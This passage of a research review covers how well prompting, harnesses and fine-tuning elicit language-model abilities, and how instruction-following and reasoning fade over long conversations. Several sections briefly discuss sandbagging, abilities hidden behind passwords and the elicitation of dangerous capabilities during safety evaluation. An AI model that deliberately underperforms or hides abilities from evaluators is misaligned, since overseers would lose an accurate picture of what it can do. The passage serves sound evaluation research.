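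Prompting can also miss an ability that nobody has hidden. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model the capitals of fictional countries using only sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." It completed those sentences almost perfectly but got 0% right when the prompt was written as a list entry, "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training on the same facts didn't help. Another model had earlier been trained on different facts in five formats. After the same training on the new capitals, it scored 97.7% on the list entries.

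The first model had still learned the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful request, it got 96.3% of the list entries right. A random state of the same size had no effect. This suggests that noise injection has another limit. It may break something that suppresses an ability, but it is unlikely to create a missing route to that ability. The right prompt can sometimes provide that route. In a related experiment, ending the list request with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%.

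These were small models recalling invented facts, so the experiment doesn't show how often complex skills get stuck in this way.

### What published scores leave out

To judge a failed test, a reader must know how the researchers ran it, but most papers don't give enough detail. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that tested AI in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Full texts were available for about a quarter of them. Where the tested model could reason before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts specified whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of the relevant full texts described the model's access to tools, 18.4% gave the date of the test, and 1.2% gave every setting that applied.

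Many of the models were also out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared them on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, but for most papers they had to assume testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points, less than half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

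About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about AI in general, so readers can easily mistake one older model's failure, under unknown settings, for a limit of the whole technology. But Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. Papers with negative conclusions did not use models significantly further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

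The agent harness can matter a great deal too. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of work. One harness was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder of the two levels tested, these were the gaps between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points:

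| Model | All runs | Without runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap, 28 points, was for Opus, which scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. I would not attribute all of it to how the harness organised the work, because the simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, and the two harnesses with identical tools helped Opus by similar amounts. The fault also arose when models fetched web pages, so the excluded runs may not have been typical. All the models ran with reasoning off, which probably lowered their scores. Still, an evaluator who had used only the simple loop would have badly underestimated Opus.

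### What a failed attempt supports

Evaluators often treat their scores as lower bounds for this reason. Starace reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, treats its estimates of the length of task models can complete this way. METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and did less for the others, so some bounds are probably looser than others.

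A lower bound is not much use to someone who needs to know that a model can't do something dangerous. How reassuring a failure is depends on how likely the effort was to succeed if the ability was there. Let h be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and d the probability that the effort would find it if so. After a failure, the probability that the model has it is

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

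If a model has a 30% chance of having an ability, and a set of prompts has a 90% chance of revealing that ability when it is present, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to about 4%. If the prompts have only a 20% chance of revealing it, the probability remains at about 26%. Trying fifty more prompts of the same kind may hardly change the chance of revealing the ability.

Evaluators can estimate d by testing their methods on abilities they have hidden themselves. One team could lock a comparable ability behind a password in a copy of the model, and another could try to recover it without the password. If the second team fails, its failure to find the ability in the real model is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. If it succeeds, the estimate still applies only to abilities hidden in a similar way, and the circuit-broken models show how much the method of hiding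 can matter.

A failed attempt to elicit an ability is most convincing when the evaluator went well beyond prompting and used good demonstrations, suitable tools and a capable harness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted elicitation method, and the evidence supports using it wherever good demonstrations exist. The evaluator can then conclude that the model stayed below a stated score despite a stated amount of help.

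How much help testers should give a model depends on what its users will be able to do. People who use a model only through a company's website can change their prompts and build their own harnesses, but usually can't change the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune the model, so failing to find a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability is not enough to show that releasing the model is safe.

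## Does an instruction keep its hold as a conversation grows?

People usually give an instruction once, at the start of a conversation, and expect the model to keep following it. In tests, models follow such instructions less and less as the conversation gets longer. The decline is much smaller than average in the best models, and repeating the instruction partly reverses it. Nearly all of these tests use instructions about style, format, language or persona, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt scaffolds, which are meant to raise ability.

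### Fifty turns with the same instruction

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. It used instructions that real users had given to chatbots, such as "All responses must be snarky" or "Don't use any pronouns", and left out the ones that models tend to obey without being asked. A language model wrote the users' questions, and another model checked every reply. A reply counted as correct only if it obeyed all the instructions in force at that point.

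They tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. These are the falls in accuracy between the first turn and the last:

| How the instructions arrived | Average of all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, all in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, one after another | 63% | 40% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

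The 63% overstates the effect of conversation length. Those conversations begin with one instruction and end with three, and following three at once is harder even in a single reply. If a model followed each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all three only 73% of the time.

Still, instructions seem harder to follow when they are added one at a time. After the third was added, accuracy was lower than in conversations that started with all three. Distance from the start can't explain this, because the later instructions were more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier instructions or combining them with the new ones.

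Some of the loss may come from truncation rather than drift. When a conversation became too long for a model, the software removed the oldest turns, which could include the instruction itself. Truncation can't explain the fall in the random mix, where every active instruction had appeared within the previous 15 turns, but later turns there may have had more active instructions.

When a new instruction replaced the old one every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, even late in the conversation. So the models could still follow a new instruction after 40 turns, but they followed each instruction less reliably as it got older. After a replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first turn, which suggests that the length of the conversation matters too.

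### Why the start of a conversation loses influence

One explanation is that the instruction has to compete with more and more text. To compute each new token, a transformer's attention heads spread a fixed amount of weight over all the tokens so far. If a head weighted every token equally, an instruction of P tokens followed by t more would receive a share of

P / (P + t).

A 50-token instruction makes up 50% of the context after 50 more tokens, 10% after 450, 5% after 950 and 1% after 4,950. In a long conversation, its share can easily fall to 1% even though nothing has been deleted.

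Real attention is far from equal, and a head can give more weight to the instruction. If each of the P instruction tokens gets w times as much weight as each of the t other tokens, the instruction's share of attention is wP / (wP + t). For a fixed w, this share still falls as the conversation grows, but later than it would with equal attention. With w = 99, a 50-token instruction has half of the attention after 4,950 other tokens and 9% after 49,500.

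Kenneth Li and colleagues made an early case for this explanation in 2024. They found that models followed a system prompt less closely within a few rounds of dialogue and attributed this to fading attention, according to Xiang's *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026).

Xiang measured how an instruction's influence fades inside a model by giving the model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written passage. Any remaining difference in the model's internal state therefore had to come from the prompt. Attention weights would have been a poor measure, because trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and on punctuation, which carry little information about the prompt.

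The difference shrank roughly as a power law, t^(−α). Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, each doubling of the text removes about a third of the remaining difference, so the difference after 1,024 tokens is about 8% of the difference after 16. The size of the original difference hardly affected the rate. In the last layer measured in one model, the difference between two unrelated sentences shrank about as fast as the difference between two sentences that varied by a single word (α = 0.70 and 0.69).

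To test whether dilution was the cause, Xiang increased the model's attention to the prompt as the text grew. With a boost that would exactly cancel the dilution if attention were spread evenly over the text, α in that layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution causes much of the fading in these models.

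These measurements are weaker evidence about a chatbot's instructions because they used base models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts were ordinary sentences followed by passages from unrelated Wikipedia articles, so they were of little use for predicting the later text. An instruction is meant to affect what comes later, and Xiang notes that a system prompt's influence may fade at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue.

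### A theorem that applies only to enormous texts

The paper also proves a limit on how much of the prompt can remain. If δ(t) is the difference in the final layer's internal state after t tokens, then

δ(t) ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model but not on t or P. The logarithm is there because later tokens can absorb information from the prompt and pass it on. As t grows, division by t eventually outweighs the logarithm, so the difference must shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that the model's internal activations stay away from zero.

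The name comes from black holes, which retain only a few properties of the matter that formed them. Xiang admits that C is so large that the bound is uninformative at the lengths measured in trained networks. It constrains anything only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, Δ was typically about 17, so for a 50-token prompt, t would have to be far more than a billion tokens. The measured values of α are therefore observations that the theorem doesn't predict, and the theorem gives no useful bound for a 50-turn chat.

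The theorem is also "conditional" in that it compares models that have read the same text after the prompt. In a real conversation, the model writes much of that text itself, so the prompt can continue to influence the model through what it has already written. Xiang let two small models write freely and trained a classifier to tell from a short stretch of the output which of two prompts the model had been given. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences in the prompts' detail, wording or genre. When the prompts were in different languages, it was still right 81 to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that has started in French tends to continue in French because the recent text is French, whether or not it still attends to the prompt.

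### Does the decline level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that saw the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They model its course as

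D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t,

where g is the systematic change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g pulls D down when it is high and up when it is low, D will hover around a fixed level.

In tests on two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2-7B, D stayed within a fairly narrow band. Restating the goal lowered its estimated level for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6. However, the controlled test lasted only eight turns, so it can't show what happens after 50. D also compares the test model with GPT-4.1 rather than measuring obedience directly, so it could stay flat if both models stopped using the requested bullet points.

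Dongre and colleagues' method for finding the stable level also has a statistical problem. They fitted the change in D at each turn as a + bD and took a negative b as evidence of a restoring force. But random noise alone produces a negative b, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. This happens even if the underlying drift is rising steadily, so a negative b isn't enough to tell levelling off from slow growth.

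Longer conversations give less reason for optimism. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports a related measure, which it calls retention, on 40 dialogue scenarios:

| Model | Turn 20 | Turn 30 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 47.5% | 40.0% | 32.5% |

Each scenario is worth 2.5 points, so DeepSeek's whole decline amounts to two scenarios. But all three models' scores were still falling after turn 30, and the large differences between them suggest that the model matters more than the number of turns.

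A power law could reconcile some of these results. If all turns are equally long and α is 0.6, the prompt's influence falls by about a third between turns 1 and 2, and by the same proportion between turns 25 and 50. Plotted turn by turn, the curve seems to level off, but it keeps falling towards zero.

### Reminding the model

Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed changing the attention calculation to guarantee the system prompt a minimum share, but this requires access to the model's internals, and most users can only add text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adding text in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total score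 between 0 and 54.

Reinjection repeated the full persona description. A reminder was two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona. For a behaviour-specific instruction, a separate model used the latest ratings to write two to four sentences telling the student which behaviours to show more or less. The software inserted each message before a single reply and then removed it. It did this on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its starting point.

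| Added text | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Reinjection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Reinjection, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the decline after the second rating, because no message could have had an effect before then. Without any help, the score had already fallen by about 8 of the 20 points it would eventually lose. Over the whole conversation, behaviour-specific instructions reduced the fall by about 61%, reinjection by about a third and reminders by about a fifth.

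The behaviour-specific instructions also had an unusual advantage, because the model that wrote them saw the current and target ratings for each of the 18 symptoms, and the final score was the sum of those ratings. The instructions could therefore improve what the judges measured without making the student more convincing in other ways. This resembles fitting a prompt to its test, and a fairer comparison would score the conversations with a different questionnaire.

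The effects of reinjection and reminders wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score changed little across an interval that contained a message (+0.8 points for reinjection and −0.6 for reminders) and fell by about 5 points across an interval without one. This is unsurprising because the software removed each message after one reply. On this schedule, the last rating came just after a message, which probably inflated the final scores. Sending messages only after the persona had drifted gave no clear overall advantage over the fixed schedule and led to at least as many messages in most conversations.

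It is also hard to say how much of the decline was a failure. A real student may show fewer symptoms as a chat goes on and the topics change, and the experiment had no human conversations for comparison. But with no added text, the average final score was so low that the persona had largely disappeared.

### Repeating the instruction every time

The simplest way to keep an instruction from fading is to repeat it in every message. *DIAL* (2026) tests this on Gemma-2-9B, an older Google model, in ten-turn conversations. The prompt included an instruction to express a concept, such as a Shakespearean style, and judges scored the result from 0 to 2.

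| Where the instruction appeared | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Every message | 1.44 | – | 1.27 |

With no instruction, the score at turn 10 was 0.16, so the original instruction had lost almost all its effect by then. Repeating it preserved most of the effect.

More than half of the loss came between the first reply and the second, when the conversation still contained little other text, so dilution is unlikely to explain it. The instruction was part of the first user message, and the model may have applied it only to that request, as a person might if told to "answer this in the style of Shakespeare". In such cases, adding "in all your replies" might help as much as a reminder does, though the experiment did not test this.

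*DIAL* provides more evidence that dilution doesn't fully explain why an instruction weakens. Its main method adjusts the model's internal state at every token, using a separate copy of the instruction that the conversation doesn't dilute. The concept score still fell from 1.55 to 0.69 over the ten turns. The method had been trained only on single replies, and the score stayed much steadier when training included earlier conversation. Learning to act on an instruction in the middle of a long conversation may therefore matter as much as being able to find it.

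Extra attention to an instruction can have side effects. When Xiang made a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model attend more to the instruction "answer only in French", the share of long answers entirely in French rose from 84% to between 94 and 100%. But the share in which the model started writing about the instruction itself in the second half rose from 19% to at least 56%. Much of this was filler, because the experiment forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In ordinary eight-turn conversations, the side effect mostly appeared in the first reply, and the improvement in following the instruction was too small to be statistically significant.

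Some chat software shortens long conversations by selecting or compressing earlier messages, which can remove the instruction. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping lasting instructions in a separate block at the start of every request. When they removed only that block, the score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. They tested only small models, but no model of any size can follow an instruction that the software has deleted.

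### Does the same happen to instructions that raise ability?

None of these experiments measured whether a scaffold given at the start still helped a model solve problems later. There is some reason to expect the benefit to fade, because dilution depends on how much text follows the instruction, whatever the instruction is about, and in Xiang's tests the rate of fading hardly depended on how much the prompts differed.

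But the effect of a scaffold such as "think step by step" may fade less. Canaverde and colleagues chose instructions that go against a model's habits. A model told to avoid all pronouns has to depart from its habits in almost every sentence, and any lapse is visible. Most current models already reason in steps, so a model that stops following "think step by step" will often still reason that way. Behaviour that training supports, such as refusing dangerous requests, could also persist for this reason.

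A rough formula makes the stakes clearer. Let p₀ be accuracy without the scaffold, pₛ accuracy with a fresh one, and h the share of questions on which an old scaffold still works as well as a fresh one. If the model otherwise behaves as though it had no scaffold, accuracy is

p₀ + h(pₛ − p₀).

If h has fallen to 0.74, a scaffold with a lift of 1 point loses about a quarter of a point, too little to notice. A scaffold with a lift of 85 points, like Jo's four headings on the car wash question, loses about 22 points. Fading therefore matters most for scaffolds that change a model's default behavior.

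The model's own replies could also maintain a scaffold, as they did with French. If the first ten answers all work through the same headings, they serve as examples for the eleventh, even if the original instruction has little influence by then. This should help when every question needs the scaffold, but much less when someone chats about other things for 40 turns and then asks a hard question, because the recent replies would be examples of quick answers. Software that hides or removes earlier reasoning would also remove the examples that follow the scaffold.

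A direct test would give a model the same long conversation and final question in three conditions: no scaffold, a scaffold only at the start, and a scaffold only in the final message. Comparing these at the same length matters because reasoning itself may get weaker in a long context. If the accuracies are p_none, p_start and p_fresh, the share of the lift that survives is

(p_start − p_none) / (p_fresh − p_none).

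If a model scores 50% without the scaffold, 56% with the old scaffold and 62% with a fresh one, the old scaffold has kept half of its effect. This estimate is meaningful only if the fresh scaffold clearly helps, because otherwise it involves dividing by a number close to zero. Researchers should run the test after both related and unrelated conversation, since related answers may help sustain the scaffold's effect.

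Repeating a short scaffold takes so few tokens that a user needn't wait for this result. Adding a 20-token sentence to each of 50 messages uses 1,000 tokens, and adding it only to the questions that need it uses fewer. But 50 copies of a page-long prompt could take up more space than the conversation itself, so it makes more sense to keep one full copy that the software never deletes and repeat only the line that applies to the current question.

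## Does problem-solving itself weaken inside a long conversation?

A model can follow an instruction at turn 20 and still solve the problem less well than it would have at turn 1. Repeating the instruction may help a model that has stopped following it, but not one that has become worse at the task itself. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often get worse at tasks during a conversation. The losses are largest when the user reveals a task bit by bit, and there may be none on easy, self-contained questions.

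### The same problem in different surroundings

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems in four conditions. In the baseline, a single message contained one problem. In the "subtask" condition, the message contained two unrelated problems. In "long input", 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, came before the problem. In "multi-turn", the model had already answered one unrelated problem, and the researchers scored only its second answer.

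The table gives accuracy on 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem, in thousands, in brackets.

| Model | Baseline | Subtask | Long input | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28.8) | 62.4 (20.2) | 67.8 (16.4) | 67.0 (17.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9.2) | 52.8 (5.6) | 67.0 (6.3) | 71.0 (7.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 (24.2) | 64.0 (17.4) | 64.0 (11.9) | 69.3 (19.8) |
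| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 (23.1) | 67.0 (13.7) | 80.3 (19.9) | 82.5 (21.7) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 (29.6) | 65.0 (19.6) | 70.8 (23.4) | 72.8 (30.4) |

Accuracy was below the baseline in every case, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning also got shorter in every case except Kimi's second turn.

Reasoning shrank most, by 74%, in Gemini's second turn on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so most of the missing reasoning had evidently been unnecessary. But when Shakespeare came before the same questions, gpt-oss-120b reasoned about two thirds less and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard ones.

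### Less checking

The models used fewer tokens mainly because they checked their answers less. On MATH-500, the Shakespeare text made Qwen3-32B reach its first candidate answer 12% sooner but cut the reasoning after that point by 36%.

To test whether the surrounding text caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in it. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the irrelevant text. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text must have made the model stop sooner. With the irrelevant text, the model also gave the same partial solutions its highest confidence rating 90% of the time, up from 62%.

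Making models check their work recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that models had written with Shakespeare plays in the prompt. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt. When the researchers removed the plays and Gemma continued from the same reasoning, it reached 71.8%, close to its baseline of 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them.

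Training a model to reason for longer didn't solve the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the tuned model wrote about 2,600 reasoning tokens, up from 1,600 before tuning. But its accuracy was 89.8%, barely above the 89.1% before tuning and well below the 96.1% the tuned model scored with no earlier conversation.

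### Does asking for maximum effort help?

Rodionov and colleagues also tried a prompt scaffold, using it to call for "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and to instruct the model to test its logic against every alternative. This lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by about 14% both with and without Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, so the reasoning remained 51% shorter with the plays than without them.

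The effect on accuracy is less clear. Without the plays, the scaffold changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.1 points across the three models tested. With the plays, it changed accuracy by +3.9 points for Gemma, +2.7 for Qwen and −2.2 for gpt-oss. If the scaffold switched a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, each of these changes would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the results can't show whether a long context makes the scaffold more or less useful.

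### Travel questions inside a dialogue

Shakespeare is an artificial distraction. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, tested something closer to a real product, a travel assistant that looks up trains, hotels and restaurants. Their benchmark, BOULDER, has eight tasks with 100 examples each:

- the price of a group's train tickets
- the price of a hotel booking
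- the last train that arrives before sunset
- how often trains run
- which restaurants are open throughout a given period
- the distance between two places
- whether one place is north, south, east or west of another
- the shortest walking route between several sights

Each question appeared once on its own, with the necessary data, and once as the last message in a conversation where the assistant had already looked up the same data.

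Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated questions, but substantially lower in the dialogue. The gap was generally widest for small models such as Qwen3 4B, but was also statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, sunset was at 19:57 and the right answer was a train that left at 17:59. Inside the dialogue, the model recommended one that left at 19:59, after sunset.

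The models usually wrote out long reasoning when a question was asked on its own. In the dialogue, they tended to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, when the reasoning could no longer improve it. Sometimes they said they lacked the right tool, and sometimes they guessed a direction from street names instead of using the coordinates. Telling the models to reply in at most two sentences often lowered scores only slightly further, because their replies were already short.

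Kartáč and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Put all the user's requests in the dialogue into one message | Higher |
| Spread the isolated question over several turns | Lower |
| Remove the tools from the dialogue | Often higher, but still below the isolated question |
| Remove only the travel topics and tools the task didn't need | Inconsistent |
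| Add the assistant's role to the isolated question | Lower for about half of the models |

The number of turns had the clearest effect, in both directions. These conversations were short, so a model can do worse with fewer than 50 turns of history.

The researchers also told the assistant to take more time when a reply required reasoning. This helped some models but left a large gap, and it did not make replies longer. An instruction to reason may therefore have little effect in a conversation where the model has settled into short, friendly replies.

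BOULDER did not test reasoning models, which Kartáč and colleagues considered too slow and expensive for this kind of service. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), turning on built-in reasoning raised scores in conversations by 7 to 14 points in the five model families that allowed a comparison. Where the delay is acceptable, turning on reasoning is probably a better remedy than adding another sentence to the prompt.

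### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In BOULDER, the last message asked a complete question. People often start with a vague request and add details later, which causes much larger losses. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split benchmark tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting.

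Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the models received a task in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Scores fell even when the task was split over only two turns. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

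Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but much less reliably.

One reason is that models often proposed a complete answer before they had all the facts, then held on to their early assumptions. The two models tested on translation did not get worse, because they could translate each new piece separately. Restating all the details at the end raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored when it got the whole task at once. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. Using fresh agents also helped in Fulcrum's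 poetry experiments.

Newer models still have this problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks from the same benchmark. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the whole task was in one message to 55.4% when the pieces were spread over several turns.

The average hides a big difference between tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Seven of the eight models, from the small Qwen3-8B to Claude Sonnet 5, scored between 36% and 43% on those queries in conversation. Such similar scores from such different models suggest that part of the drop may come from how the researchers split or scored the database tasks.

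Chen and colleagues also added two questions in which the user checked a detail without changing it. These questions lowered average accuracy by another 4.4 points, and Claude Sonnet 5's score on code fell from 88% to 58%.

The loss can be much smaller when each request is closer to a separate task. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. This gap may overstate the decline, because the judge model had no access to the results of earlier tool calls and so could not always identify the source of the agent's information.

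### What causes the loss?

In Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, the explanation is that models keep their ability but misunderstand what the user wants. They write the probability of a reply as

p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(reply | intent) × p(intent | conversation),

which has the same form as the formula for choosing among kinds of text. The first factor is how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and they argue that this stays about the same. The second is how well it infers the request from the conversation, and they argue that this is what gets worse.

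To test this, they added a "mediator", a model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request before another model answers it. The mediator follows rules that a language model derived from a few earlier failures and successes. Splitting the tasks lowered GPT-5.2's score from 92.7% to 48.5%, and the mediator raised it to 72.6%. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%, so shortening the context was not enough.

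This supports the view that much of the ability survives. But Liu and colleagues also argue that better models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That conflicts with their own test, where the user has normally revealed all the necessary information by the end. The mediator's rules came from the same benchmark, so the mediator may have learned the habits of one simulated user.

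Another explanation is that a model's own earlier replies mislead it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the tasks had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so removing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

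Results again varied widely around the average. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that require calling software functions but fell by 0.13 on code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. About half of the failures on tasks with right or wrong answers became successes, while 15% of the successes became failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since rerunning the same conversation can give a different result. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues found almost the same benefit when the neutral text was as long as the original replies, so the shorter context doesn't explain the benefit.

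Removing the model's earlier replies seems to help more in maths. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini solved 33 of 48 divided maths problems when its earlier replies stayed in the conversation and 43 when they were removed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also reports a partial recovery in maths.

### When early mistakes carry forward

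Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which three older models had to track a changing quantity, such as a budget or warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. Accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher when a correct summary of the current state replaced the conversation.

A fall like this can happen even if the model gets no worse at solving each step. Suppose it updates a total correctly with probability q each turn and never repairs a mistake. The chance that the total is still right after t turns is qᵗ, which is 12% after 20 turns if q = 0.9. The summary corrected the total, shortened the context and removed the earlier replies all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. But it shows why a task that builds on earlier answers is riskier at turn 20 than a new question.

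### Small models that improved with length

Longer conversations don't always make answers worse. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 factual yes/no questions from BoolQ, with "I don't know" also allowed as an answer. They asked each question either immediately or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were routine confirmations, talk about the topic, talk about invented things with similar names, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer.

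Phi-4-mini became more accurate as conversations of all four kinds grew longer, and DeepSeek-7B did so for three of the four. Qwen2.5-7B improved after longer runs of routine confirmations. It got worse only after misleading conversations, where it also answered "I don't know" less often, so its mistakes became harder to notice.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to respond. On immediate questions, DeepSeek-7B was right 14% of the time, wrong 44% and unsure 42%, far worse than guessing. After routine confirmations, it said "I don't know" less often as conversations got longer, so the extra turns may simply have made it more willing to answer.

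These results don't really conflict with the losses on harder tasks. Answering a short factual question takes little reasoning, so a model loses little by reasoning less, and the model doesn't have to combine details from earlier turns. Neergaard and colleagues do show that the number of turns alone predicts accuracy poorly.

### Can a scaffold tested on single questions be trusted at turn 20?

Tests on short prompts can't establish how much a brief instruction helps in a long conversation, except perhaps on easy, self-contained questions. The gain could be smaller there if the model ignores the instruction. It could also be larger if the conversation has led the model to answer without working through the problem, because asking for steps would restore that work.

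A brief instruction can stop working within a few turns. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models keep a running sum and told them "Think step by step before answering." After a few turns, the models stopped writing out their reasoning because they copied the answer format in the earlier replies. The researchers kept the reasoning in the conversation to prevent this.

Training may reduce the problem. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that adding multi-turn conversations to a small Olmo model's training data improved its replies at every turn and made them decline less over a conversation. For now, someone with a hard problem at turn 20 should probably start a new conversation and put the whole problem and the scaffold in the first message. Reinjection would restore the instruction but leave the earlier text in place.

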